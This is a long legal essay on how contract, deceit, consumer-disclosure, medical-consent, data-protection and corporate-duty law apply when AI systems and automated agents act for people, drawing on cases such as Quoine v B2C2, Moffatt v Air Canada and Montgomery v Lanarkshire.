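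Businesses sometimes deny responsibility for what their software says. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, although the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected this and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to keep its website accurate, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding offer.

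### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it as a market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers would always have someone to trade with. One of its executives estimated that it did about 98% of the market making on the exchange. A program set Quoine's prices by checking other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the old orders ran out.

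Two customers were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. On 19 April there were so few orders left that the exchange's software calculated, wrongly, that these customers might not be able to repay. The software then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

One of the remaining sellers was B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of this software, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for nearly 3,093 bitcoin.

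The trades happened late in the evening, and B2C2's two founders watched the market only from 8 am to 6 pm London winter time, according to the trial ruling, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019). Early the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, although its own terms made filled orders irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were never valid because the customers had bought by mistake.

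### What the programmer knew

This defence, *unilateral mistake*, is one of the few parts of contract law that depend on what the parties actually thought. A contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. A buyer who realises that a seller typed $5 instead of $500 cannot insist on paying $5. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside in equity, a body of law that softens strict rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. English courts doubt that they have this equitable power.

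Four of the five appeal judges held that the trades were valid. In their view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but had made no mistake about the terms, because both programs had run exactly as written. English law has long made buyers bear the risk of such assumptions. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer thought he was buying old oats when the farmer was selling new ones. Even if the farmer knew of his mistake, the trainer would be bound unless he also believed that the farmer was promising old oats and the farmer knew he believed that.

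The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case there was a legally relevant mistake. Nobody at the firm knew the trades were happening, so the judges considered the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. He did not need to foresee the exact mistake. His knowledge was relevant from the writing of the program until each trade, so it would have counted against him if he had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the software running to exploit it.

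The evidence favoured Boonen. His software would stop without a price to work from, so it had a fallback price, which he had lowered from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price unlikely. The trial judge had called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that the parties had agreed to deal by algorithm without reserving any right to review the results, so a court should not give them that right afterwards.

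The court that convicted Coscia of spoofing also reasoned from a program back to the person who had commissioned it. But Coscia had a plan that covered every order his program placed, while Boonen had only taken a precaution against an event he barely considered.

Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court who sat on the appeal, dissented. He agreed that the customers had not, strictly speaking, been mistaken about a term, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He reasoned that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades and the state of the market would have recognised a fundamental error at once, as Boonen did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. B2C2 could still return the bitcoin without harming anyone. If its software had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer, a court could have refused to unwind the trades.

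The majority's rule provides certainty, which is valuable on an exchange where one trade can lead to several others within seconds. But it makes the defence very hard to use, because programmers write fallback values for situations they have not thought through. When the test is actual knowledge, a programmer who never wonders who would pay 10 bitcoin is safer than one who does. Lord Mance's test avoids that problem and seems fairer on these facts. It would be harder to apply to a price only twice the market rate, since traders might reasonably disagree about whether it was an error.

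### When nobody chose the price

The majority developed its test for *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A court can start from the price such a program quoted, find the instruction that produced it, and ask the programmer why it was there. A learned model has no such instruction, because its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. It may also produce different outputs from the same input. Its developer may know nothing about trading in ether, and the firm that deploys it may have asked only for profitable trades. If a learned model had quoted a price of 10 bitcoin on 19 April, no programmer could have explained why. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for cases where a computer might be said to have "a mind of its own".

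Under the majority's reasoning, the mistaken party can still sometimes succeed. A court can consider what the person running the software knew, as well as what the programmer knew, and knowledge of a type of mistake is enough. If a firm has watched its agent exploit obvious pricing errors for a month and keeps it running for that reason, a court could find that the firm knew enough. In the agent's first week, probably nobody would have the relevant knowledge, so the defence would fail however absurd the price.

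Some scholars see a difficulty even earlier, when the contract is formed. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes L. H. Scholz's view that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On that view, the homeowner's request for "enough" paint might not commit her to buying anything. But the shop received only an order for 40 tins, and the objective theory protects its reasonable understanding of that order.

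UNCITRAL considered adding a rule to the Model Law to help judges establish a party's state of mind. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The drafters left the rule out because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and they trusted judges to identify the relevant factors in each case. The Model Law therefore offers little help on this point to a judge dealing with a learned model.

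### Lying to a system

People can also lie to software. A claimant who sues for deceit must prove that the defendant made a false statement dishonestly (scienter) and that the claimant acted because of it (reliance). Scienter is hard to prove when an AI agent made the statement, and reliance is hard to prove when a machine received it.

The English Commercial Court's ruling in *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) concerns roughly £1.4 billion that Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid out between 2012 and 2015 on 4,170 invalid claims for refunds of dividend tax. SKAT argued that the claim documents had falsely presented the applicants as shareholders who had received taxed dividends. One clerk, Sven Nielsen, handled well over 90% of all such refund claims, and by 2015 he was processing 70 to 80 a day. He checked that he had the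 right form and supporting papers and that the figures agreed. The judge found that his job did not include considering what the documents meant.

Nielsen, though a person, did roughly what a simple program could have done, so the judge, Mr Justice Andrew Baker, had to consider whether a system can rely on a statement that no one thinks about. He concluded that it can. Suppose the paint shop's website gives a discount only to customers who tick a box to declare that they are professional decorators. A customer who ticks it falsely has deceived the shop, even if no employee sees the form. The people who designed the form relied on the declaration in advance, and that reliance takes effect whenever the website grants a discount. The judge thought the same reasoning would apply to a clerk who merely checked for ticks. SKAT lost on the facts, so these remarks did not decide the case, but they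 are careful and follow earlier English authority.

SKAT called no witness who could explain why its refund system required those documents. Other evidence suggested that its officials knew the documents did not establish a right to a refund. One official wrote in February 2012 that he dared not put a figure on the losses from unjustified claims. The Commercial Court called SKAT's checks on refund claims "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". In its view, SKAT would have paid even if the covering letters had described the payments accurately. It also found that the documents mostly did not make the statements SKAT complained about. According to *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Dechert, the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

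Dechert advises businesses that they will have to show how a system's design depends on the truth of what people tell it. This is easy for a tick-box and much harder for a learned model, which might weigh an applicant's declaration alongside hundreds of other details. But experts can test whether a false statement made a difference to a model, which they could not do with Nielsen. They can run the model again without the statement, many times if its outputs vary, and see whether it still approves the payment. A court might also want evidence that somebody had set up the model to take such statements into account.

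### Disclosures that no person reads

Consumer law relies on buyers reading before they pay. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an online shop must prominently display the main features of the goods and the total price just before the customer places the order. The order button must make clear that clicking it commits the customer to pay; otherwise, the customer owes nothing. American courts ask whether a website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the customer did something that clearly showed agreement. In *Berman v Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that two websites had mentioned in tiny grey print.

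Print size matters much less to an AI agent that reads the text behind the page than to a person looking at the screen. An agent can read the full terms, which few people do, and compare them with those of ten other shops, so it could make better use of disclosures than most buyers. But even if the paint shop displayed "40 tins, total $2,000" in the largest type on the page, the homeowner would learn nothing until the agent told her or the paint arrived. Lawmakers wanted the button to make buyers notice that they were about to spend money, but an agent can click it without the buyer noticing.

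If the shop has informed only the homeowner's agent, it is unclear whether it has informed her. If she had sent a human assistant, the law would generally treat her as knowing what the assistant learned about the purchase. A court might well treat software she chose the same way, since the shop has no other way to reach her before the order. UNCITRAL left the question to other laws. Under article 9 of the Model Law, existing disclosure duties continue to apply, and under article 10 nobody escapes a legal duty merely by using an automated system. The European Law Institute adopted more specific model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025, according to a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

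Disclosure still has some value, because the shop's description helps determine what the shop must deliver and a regulator can check it for accuracy. But the homeowner has lost her chance to change her mind, and the company that supplies the agent is best placed to restore it. Lawmakers could require that company to show her the quantity and total price before the agent makes any purchase above an amount she has chosen.

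Agents may also make courts less forgiving towards buyers. Air Canada said its correct policy was available elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which page to trust. An airline could argue that a customer whose agent read both pages in a second has a weaker excuse.

### Three repairs for a $2,000 order

Suppose the homeowner discovers the order for 40 tins the next morning, after the shop has mixed the paint. The shop could resell the 36 tins she doesn't need, but only at a discount, and would lose $15 on each, or $540 in all. She lives in the United States, which has no general cooling-off period for online purchases.

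If the law attributes the order to the person who deployed the agent, she owes the full $2,000. She is probably also the user under the Model Law, because she gave the agent its task and would have benefited from the paint. This rule lets the shop mix paint with confidence and gives her a reason to choose her agent carefully. But she can't easily find out how often the agent confuses areas with quantities, while its supplier can. If the agent overspent by $1,800 once in every 10,000 purchases, the supplier could cover the cost by charging 18 cents a purchase. The Model Law leaves any claim against the supplier to other law, and the supplier's own terms may well limit what she can recover.

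A limit on the agent's authority would be cheaper for everyone if the payment system enforced it. With a $300 ceiling, the payment would fail and the shop would not start mixing. A ceiling that appears only in the homeowner's instructions to the agent is much less useful. If someone leads outsiders to believe that a human agent has authority, they must usually honour a contract the agent makes, even if the agent ignored private instructions. The shop could make the same argument here, and the homeowner might again owe $2,000. Even an enforced ceiling would let through a smaller error, such as six tins for $300.

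Financial markets already have limits of this kind. As the Singapore International Commercial Court explained, a limit order sets the highest price a buyer will pay, whereas a market order is filled at the best price available, whatever it is. Quoine's exchange used market orders to buy ether for the two customers. If it had capped those orders at even ten times the usual rate, the trades with B2C2 could not have happened.

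UNCITRAL also offers an optional rule, article 8, that lets people escape some surprising transactions. The shop could not rely on the order if the homeowner could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She could probably show that nobody would expect to receive ten times the paint they needed. Showing that the shop should have known would be harder, because decorators often buy 40 tins. Unless something revealed the error, such as a delivery note mentioning a single hallway, she would still owe $2,000.

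If the agent had paid $12,500 a tin, 250 times the normal price, the shop could hardly claim not to have noticed. Article 8 is therefore much better suited to absurd prices than to wrong quantities. It might have helped the customers in *Quoine*, since it covers what a reasonable trader in B2C2's position would have known. But B2C2 could have answered that the exchange's terms made filled orders irreversible, because the parties' agreement overrides article 8.

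A legislature could go further and let buyers cancel, within a day, any order their agent placed outside their instructions, provided they cover the seller's loss. The homeowner would then pay $200 for the four tins and $540 to cover the shop's loss on the other 36, or $740 in total. If she cancelled before the shop started mixing, she might pay only the $200. She would need to prove what she had asked for, but the agent's records should show that. For household purchases this seems the fairest of the three repairs, because the shop loses nothing and she avoids paying full price for 36 tins she didn't ask for.

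It would work badly on an exchange. A trader could keep an agent's purchase if the price of bitcoin rose overnight and blame the agent if it fell, so the compensation would have to include any fall in price. By morning the bitcoin might also have been transferred several more times. A price ceiling works better there because it stops the trade before anyone else depends on it.

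## Obtaining informed consent to treatment and to data use

A signed consent form gives a surgeon little protection if the patient did not know what the operation involved, whereas a paint shop can often hold a buyer to an order she never meant to place. For consent to be valid, the patient must have *capacity*, the ability to understand and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. The doctor must disclose *material* information, meaning anything significant enough to matter to the choice. The patient must then choose freely, before the treatment starts. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who cannot decide.

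Courts disagree about how to decide which information is material. Under the *reasonable-physician standard*, which the Kansas Supreme Court used in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court adopted the *reasonable-patient standard*, under which doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The surgeon in that case had not warned a young man that an operation for back pain could paralyse him. American states are split about evenly between the two standards, according to Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and some require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

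British courts left disclosure to doctors' professional judgement until *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, believing that most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and any risks that they know, or should know, this particular patient would find significant. A violinist, for example, might care about a small risk of numb fingers that most people would accept.

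Finding out what a patient cares about takes time, and consent was often rushed even before AI arrived. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49% finished their consent discussions in ten minutes or less. Hospitals commonly ask for consent on the morning of the operation.

### Whether the doctor must mention the AI

Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer who could have surgery or let doctors monitor the tumour. His doctor recommends surgery and explains its risks, including incontinence, but does not mention that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, tumour size and medical records. American courts had not dealt with such a case, so Cohen looked for the closest comparisons.

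If the AI system is one more source of information, like a journal article, the doctor need not mention it, because no court expects doctors to list everything that influenced them. But the system could also resemble a substitute doctor, which could support a duty to disclose it. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had asked for a particular urologist, but two colleagues operated instead, and New Jersey's supreme court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. The comparison is stronger when the doctor adopts the AI's recommendation automatically. However, the case was about surgery, and patients may be less likely to expect that only their chosen doctor will be involved when the doctor is only giving advice.

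Cohen also considers conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), California's supreme court required a doctor to disclose his research and financial interest in a patient's cells. A hospital that adopted an AI system to cut costs might have a similar duty. Cohen is less persuaded that doctors must disclose a system merely because nobody can explain its reasoning. Doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients how it works, and what matters is good evidence that it is effective.

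Cohen concludes that doctors who don't tell patients they used AI will generally not be liable. A claim is more plausible if the patient asked and the doctor lied, if the AI played an unusually large role, or if the AI served some goal other than the patient's health. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, took much the same view of the law in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She recommends "proportionate transparency", under which doctors would owe patients a fuller explanation the more the AI influenced treatment.

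The rules on causation make these claims even harder to win. A patient must normally show that an undisclosed risk occurred and that he, or a prudent person in his position, would have decided differently if told of it. Suppose Cohen's patient has the operation and becomes incontinent, a risk his doctor warned him about. He can then complain only that he did not know about the AI. He would have to show that a prudent patient who knew about it would have refused surgery, which is difficult if most specialists would have recommended surgery anyway.

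Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports surveys in which 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use. This is some evidence that AI use is material under the reasonable-patient standard, but it is incomplete because a patient can want to know something that would not change their decision.

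In a 2025 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a way for hospitals to decide what to tell patients about AI tools. Hospitals would consider how likely a tool is to cause physical harm, allowing for the chance that a clinician catches its errors, and how useful it would be to patients to know about the tool. They would ask for consent if both were high, notify patients if only one was, and otherwise do neither. For example, they would tell patients that AI had drafted an email from their doctor, because patients might then question anything that looked odd. Mello and her colleagues also want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it, according to the Greenwall Foundation, which supports work in bioethics.

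*Consent All the Way Down*, an essay on Stanford Law School's website, criticises the framework for relying on clinicians to catch errors while acknowledging that people tend to defer to machines. A hospital that cannot measure a tool's risks also has an incentive to rate them as low, since a low rating requires no action. In a 2025 survey cited in the essay, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. These objections are good reasons to have someone outside the hospital check its risk ratings, but the framework's reluctance to disclose everything is reasonable. In one line of research, patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' messages, but rated them much lower after learning that AI had written them.

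Some ethicists doubt that disclosure is the right remedy. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) argues that they are not, and that a disclosure rule might help hospitals avoid blame for using a system badly. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, by Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London, compares choosing AI tools with setting standards for hospital equipment or sterile operating rooms, which do not depend on each patient's consent. The comparison is persuasive about safety, because patients cannot test software, but less so when the software's recommendation depends on how much weight it gives to survival or continence, since the patient can best judge how much each matters.

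### State disclosure laws

State legislatures have moved faster than courts. The law firm Holland & Knight reported in May 2026 that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare. But 22 states have enacted 33 health AI bills this year, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*.

Texas has two overlapping laws on disclosing AI use to patients. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI to diagnose or recommend treatment to tell their patients and review every record the AI creates. HB 149's disclosure requirement, in force since January 2026, applies to any AI system used in a health care service or treatment. The law's definition, as quoted by the American Medical Association, includes all "services related to human health"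 that a licensed individual provides. According to the law firm Akerman, the disclosure must be conspicuous, in writing, and made no later than the interaction itself, except in emergencies.

Other states focus on particular uses of AI. California requires a notice when generative AI is used to write to patients about clinical matters, unless a clinician has read and reviewed the message. A Rhode Island law signed in June 2026 covers AI tools that document visits (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use*, 2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026), in force since August, requires clinicians to tell patients before an appointment if AI will transcribe it. A licensing board can discipline clinicians who don't, but patients cannot sue them without showing gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A bill introduced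 in Hawaii in 2026 would cover any AI recommendation that a provider uses as a basis for a consequential decision about a patient (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026).

The laws in force require only notice, which is much weaker than consent. A Texas clinic could probably comply by adding a line to its arrival form, which patients fill in before anyone knows whether they have a tumour to treat. California's exception gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each message, but a clinician who only glances at it may claim the exception too.

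Even an express right to refuse may not protect a patient in practice. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, XY, who wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and so refuses to let AI record the visit. The consent form promises that refusing will not affect care. But an assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor says he now relies on the tool for his notes. XY gives in and never asks about the drugs. Gerke and Simon think informed-consent law probably does not require the doctor to disclose the tool, because transcription is not treatment. Wiretapping laws, however, may require consent to the recording.

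### From the first scan to the operation

Consent law works best when a doctor proposes a treatment and waits for an answer. Some hospital software leaves no such pause. A program may recalculate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes, and once it raises an alarm there is no time to discuss it. The hospital could ask for consent on admission, but the patient would be agreeing to months of design choices and thousands of future calculations that nobody can describe in detail. Triage software, which sets the order in which specialists read scans, is even less suited to individual consent. Each patient's place in the queue depends on everybody else's, so a hospital could hardly run a separate queue for each person who objects. The doctrine fails for both uses, and independent testing would protect patients better than asking them to sign another consent form.

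Cohen's prostate patient has more opportunities to choose. Suppose his hospital uses AI throughout his care.

| Stage | What the software does | What staff could ask him |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Will rank his scan in the queue and mark suspicious areas | Whether he accepts AI assistance in reading it |
| After the scan | Marks an area that the radiologist also finds suspicious | Whether to have a biopsy |
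| After the biopsy | Will rank surgery against monitoring | Which outcomes matter most to him |
| Consultation | Has ranked surgery first | Whether he wants surgery, monitoring or a second opinion |
| Two weeks before surgery | Answers his questions through an app | Whether anything has changed his mind |
| Morning of surgery | Sends the surgeon a record of those questions | Whether he still agrees |
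| During surgery | Warns of a likely fall in blood oxygen | Nothing, because he is unconscious |
| Recovery | Estimates his risk of complications continuously | Whether he accepts further monitoring |

The law concentrates on the consultation, but it is more useful to ask how a model ranked the treatments just beforehand. Suppose the model estimates that 97% of similar patients survive ten years with surgery and 96% with monitoring, while 15% have lasting incontinence after surgery and 3% with monitoring. Its designers built it to rank treatments by survival, so it puts surgery first. A man who cares strongly about continence could sensibly prefer monitoring. If the doctor shows him both options with all four figures, he can still make his own choice, as the doctrine assumes.

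If she mentions only surgery, he will be choosing between an operation and nothing. American doctors generally have to disclose reasonable alternatives, so she would risk liability. British law may protect him less. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need only discuss the alternatives they consider reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. If most specialists come to rely on similar models, an option the models rank low could gradually stop counting as reasonable. Decisions that software designers made years earlier would then deprive patients of a choice that *Montgomery* was meant to give them. Insurers might have the same effect if they paid only for the treatment the model recommends.

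*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) warns against hiding value judgements in the ranking of options. It recommends giving patients absolute figures for the same outcomes under each treatment, and recording both the estimate and the reasons for the decision. A hospital could also have doctors write down the patient's priorities before seeing the software's ranking, so that the ranking does not influence their questions.

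### Chatbots that explain the operation

AI may also give patients some of the time that surgeons lack. To test what the British public thinks of this, Allen and colleagues randomly divided 376 participants into three groups. Everyone read the same conversation about removing a gallbladder. One group believed the patient was talking to the surgeon, another to a junior doctor, and the third to an AI app called Consent-GPT. The doctors' conversations took ten minutes on the morning of surgery, while the app was available for two weeks beforehand.

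According to Koliou and colleagues, 87.6% judged the AI-supported consent valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it, compared with more than 93% for either doctor. So more than a quarter of that group thought the consent valid but were not satisfied with it. The participants were 60 or younger, with a median age of 32, so the study provides little evidence about the older patients who have many of the operations.

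Trials with real patients suggest that chatbots can help with informed consent. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies. In a Turkish trial, patients who could put questions to GPT-3 understood the risks of coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, significantly better than those who spoke only to a doctor. In a Canadian trial, men considering a vasectomy who used ChatGPT before their appointment had consultations averaging 7.7 minutes rather than 10.6, and clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8 rather than 6.7. *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial in China in which knee-replacement patients were less anxious after an AI-assisted consent process.

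Patients and staff knew who had used the chatbot, which could easily have affected the ratings of understanding and anxiety. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which 11 of 13 older interactive tools, such as computer programs that quiz patients, improved comprehension. The chatbot's benefit may therefore come partly from giving patients time to go over the information, rather than from the language model itself.

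Early chatbots also made mistakes. Dababneh and colleagues reviewed one study in which surgeons judged that 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers about spinal surgery contained serious medical errors, and another in which 37% of the references it gave did not exist. These models are several generations old, so current ones probably do better. But simplifying a consent form may also weaken its description of the risks. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model edited Korean consent forms for liver surgery, the forms became easier to read, but reviewers gave lower ratings to their descriptions of the risks.

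Patients may also feel that they are not being treated as people. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent*, Teasdale, Mills and Costello (2024) had 86 laypeople and medical staff discuss a tonsillectomy with GPT-4. Dababneh and colleagues report that 86% of the participants found the information clear and 71% felt sufficiently informed, but only 57% felt respected.

### A duty that belongs to the surgeon

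Some courts have barred surgeons from delegating these conversations even to other people. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), a patient had discussed her brain surgery partly with the surgeon's physician assistant. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the surgeon had to provide the information himself, so a jury could not count what the assistant had told the patient. In 2021, the state's legislature let surgeons delegate the task to other qualified practitioners. A chatbot is not a practitioner, so a Pennsylvania surgeon who relied on one alone would probably not obtain valid consent. In Britain, surgeons may delegate part of the process to a junior doctor but remain responsible for it.

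*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes a four-phase compromise. A doctor first discusses the patient's goals and introduces an app. The patient then asks the app questions at home, for as long as necessary. The app writes a report listing the patient's questions and concerns and any signs of misunderstanding or pressure. Finally, the doctor reads the report, discusses whatever remains unclear and confirms consent. The paper argues that people already make big decisions with help from relatives and advisers, and that patients might ask software questions they would be embarrassed to ask a surgeon.

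The case for this arrangement is strong as long as the final conversation is a real discussion. Saving 2.9 minutes per patient, as in the vasectomy trial, would free about half an hour for every ten patients. A hospital could spend that time on the patients who are most confused, or it could book three more appointments. If it keeps choosing the extra appointments, the final conversation may eventually involve little more than getting a signature, much as a Nevada referee might come to only glance at an AI draft instead of reviewing it.

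When an app handles part of the consent process, the surgeon should still do the tasks that require meeting the patient. Koliou and colleagues argue that neither a fluent answer nor a completed quiz can establish that someone has capacity or is choosing freely. A relative may have been typing the answers. An app can record that a patient called the risk of incontinence acceptable, but the surgeon may notice that he looked at his wife before saying so. Asking the patient to explain the alternatives in his own words takes a minute or two and is a better check than asking whether he has any questions. With these safeguards, the doctrine of informed consent is strained but still works, and many patients would understand more than they do now. Without them, the surgeon would be certifying consent that no doctor had discussed with the patient.

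### Consent to data use

People consent to data use far more often than to surgery, and with much less thought. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear action. Clicking a button can be enough, and most people click within seconds. *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2008 estimate that an average American would need about 30 working days a year to read every privacy policy they encounter. Most readers could not judge the risks anyway, and those who could would still have to accept the terms or give up the service. Consent was therefore already largely uninformed when people clicked for themselves, despite the legal requirement.

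An AI agent could actually read the policies, but it could also agree to something the person would refuse. Suppose XY tells an agent to "fill in the clinic's forms before Thursday", and the agent ticks a box that lets the clinic record the visit, which XY would have refused. Contract law often binds people to what their agents appear to agree to, because the other party may already have acted on the agreement, as when a shop has mixed paint to order. The clinic has no comparable reason to rely on the tick, since it can ask XY at the start of the visit. Data-protection consent must also express the person's own wishes about a specific use, which an instruction to fill in forms does not do. A court would have good reason to hold that XY never consented.

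A more detailed instruction could be enough. If XY had told the agent to allow recording only for medical notes, the agent would only be communicating a choice XY had already made. The limit on purpose matters. Gerke and Simon describe *US v Hollern*, in which patients agreed to let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment. He was convicted under the federal wiretapping law.

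Refusing in advance is safer than consenting in advance. California already requires many businesses to honour a browser signal that tells them not to sell or share the user's data. If such a signal is too broad, the user can change it later and usually loses little. If an agent consents too broadly, a company may share the data or train a model on it before the user finds out, and withdrawing consent will not fully undo either. Lawmakers could therefore let agents refuse freely but require them to ask the user before agreeing to any new use of sensitive information such as health records.

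*Consent All the Way Down* favours having intermediaries evaluate risks instead of individuals. These could be AI agents with limited legal powers or organisations with an enforceable duty to act in people's interests. The essay acknowledges that no such intermediaries yet exist in healthcare and that creating them would be very difficult. A company that supplies AI agents for free and earns money from data would have a reason to design them to agree to data requests, so a duty of loyalty would need to come with a ban on payments from the businesses that want the data. Lawmakers could also prohibit some especially harmful uses of data, even when people have consented to them.

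## Meeting a company director's duty of care when AI informs the decision

Company directors already owe the duty of loyalty that some reformers want to impose on data intermediaries. A director is a *fiduciary*, someone who manages property or affairs for people who depend on their skill and judgement. Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains that shareholders trust directors to look after their investment, and directors accept the role on those terms. About two-thirds of the largest American companies were incorporated in Delaware in 2022, so its courts decide many of the most important cases.

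*The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes two main duties of directors. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own, so a director may not steer an overpriced contract to a firm she owns. The duty of care requires directors to learn the important facts before they decide and to look critically at what managers tell them.

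Under the business judgment rule, a court will not ask whether a decision was wise if the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. Shareholders who complain of carelessness must prove gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A board that loses $400 million on a bad purchase can win in court if it studied the purchase properly. The judge will consider how much time the directors had to decide, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice.

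### Two hours to sell a company

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerned Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, suggested to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker that he buy the company for $55 a share, or $690 million, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had chosen $55 by working out how much debt a buyer could repay from Trans Union's own cash, not by valuing the company. Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening.

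Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, said that $55 was within the range of a fair price but at the beginning of it. Nobody asked why or asked to see his study, which would have shown that he had never tried to value the company. After about two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and no director had read it.

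The directors were experienced, and the outside directors included four people who ran companies and a former business school dean. The trial judge ruled in their favour, partly because they had considered the sale again in October and January. The Supreme Court reversed and held that they had been grossly negligent. It judged the decision by what they knew on 20 September and found that their later efforts had not cured it. Two hours might have been enough in an emergency, or with proper documents and advance notice. The court also said that the law does not always require an outside valuation. A few questions to Romans would have told the directors most of what they needed to know.

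The ruling alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies add *exculpation clauses* to their charters. These clauses protect directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A court can still block a careless deal before it closes. After the ruling, boards began to buy written opinions on price from investment banks and to keep fuller minutes, so they could show a judge how they had deliberated.

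### Whether software can be an expert

Directors can't investigate everything themselves. Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information presented to the board by officers, employees, board committees or "any other person". If the source is an outsider, the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and the person must have been selected with reasonable care.

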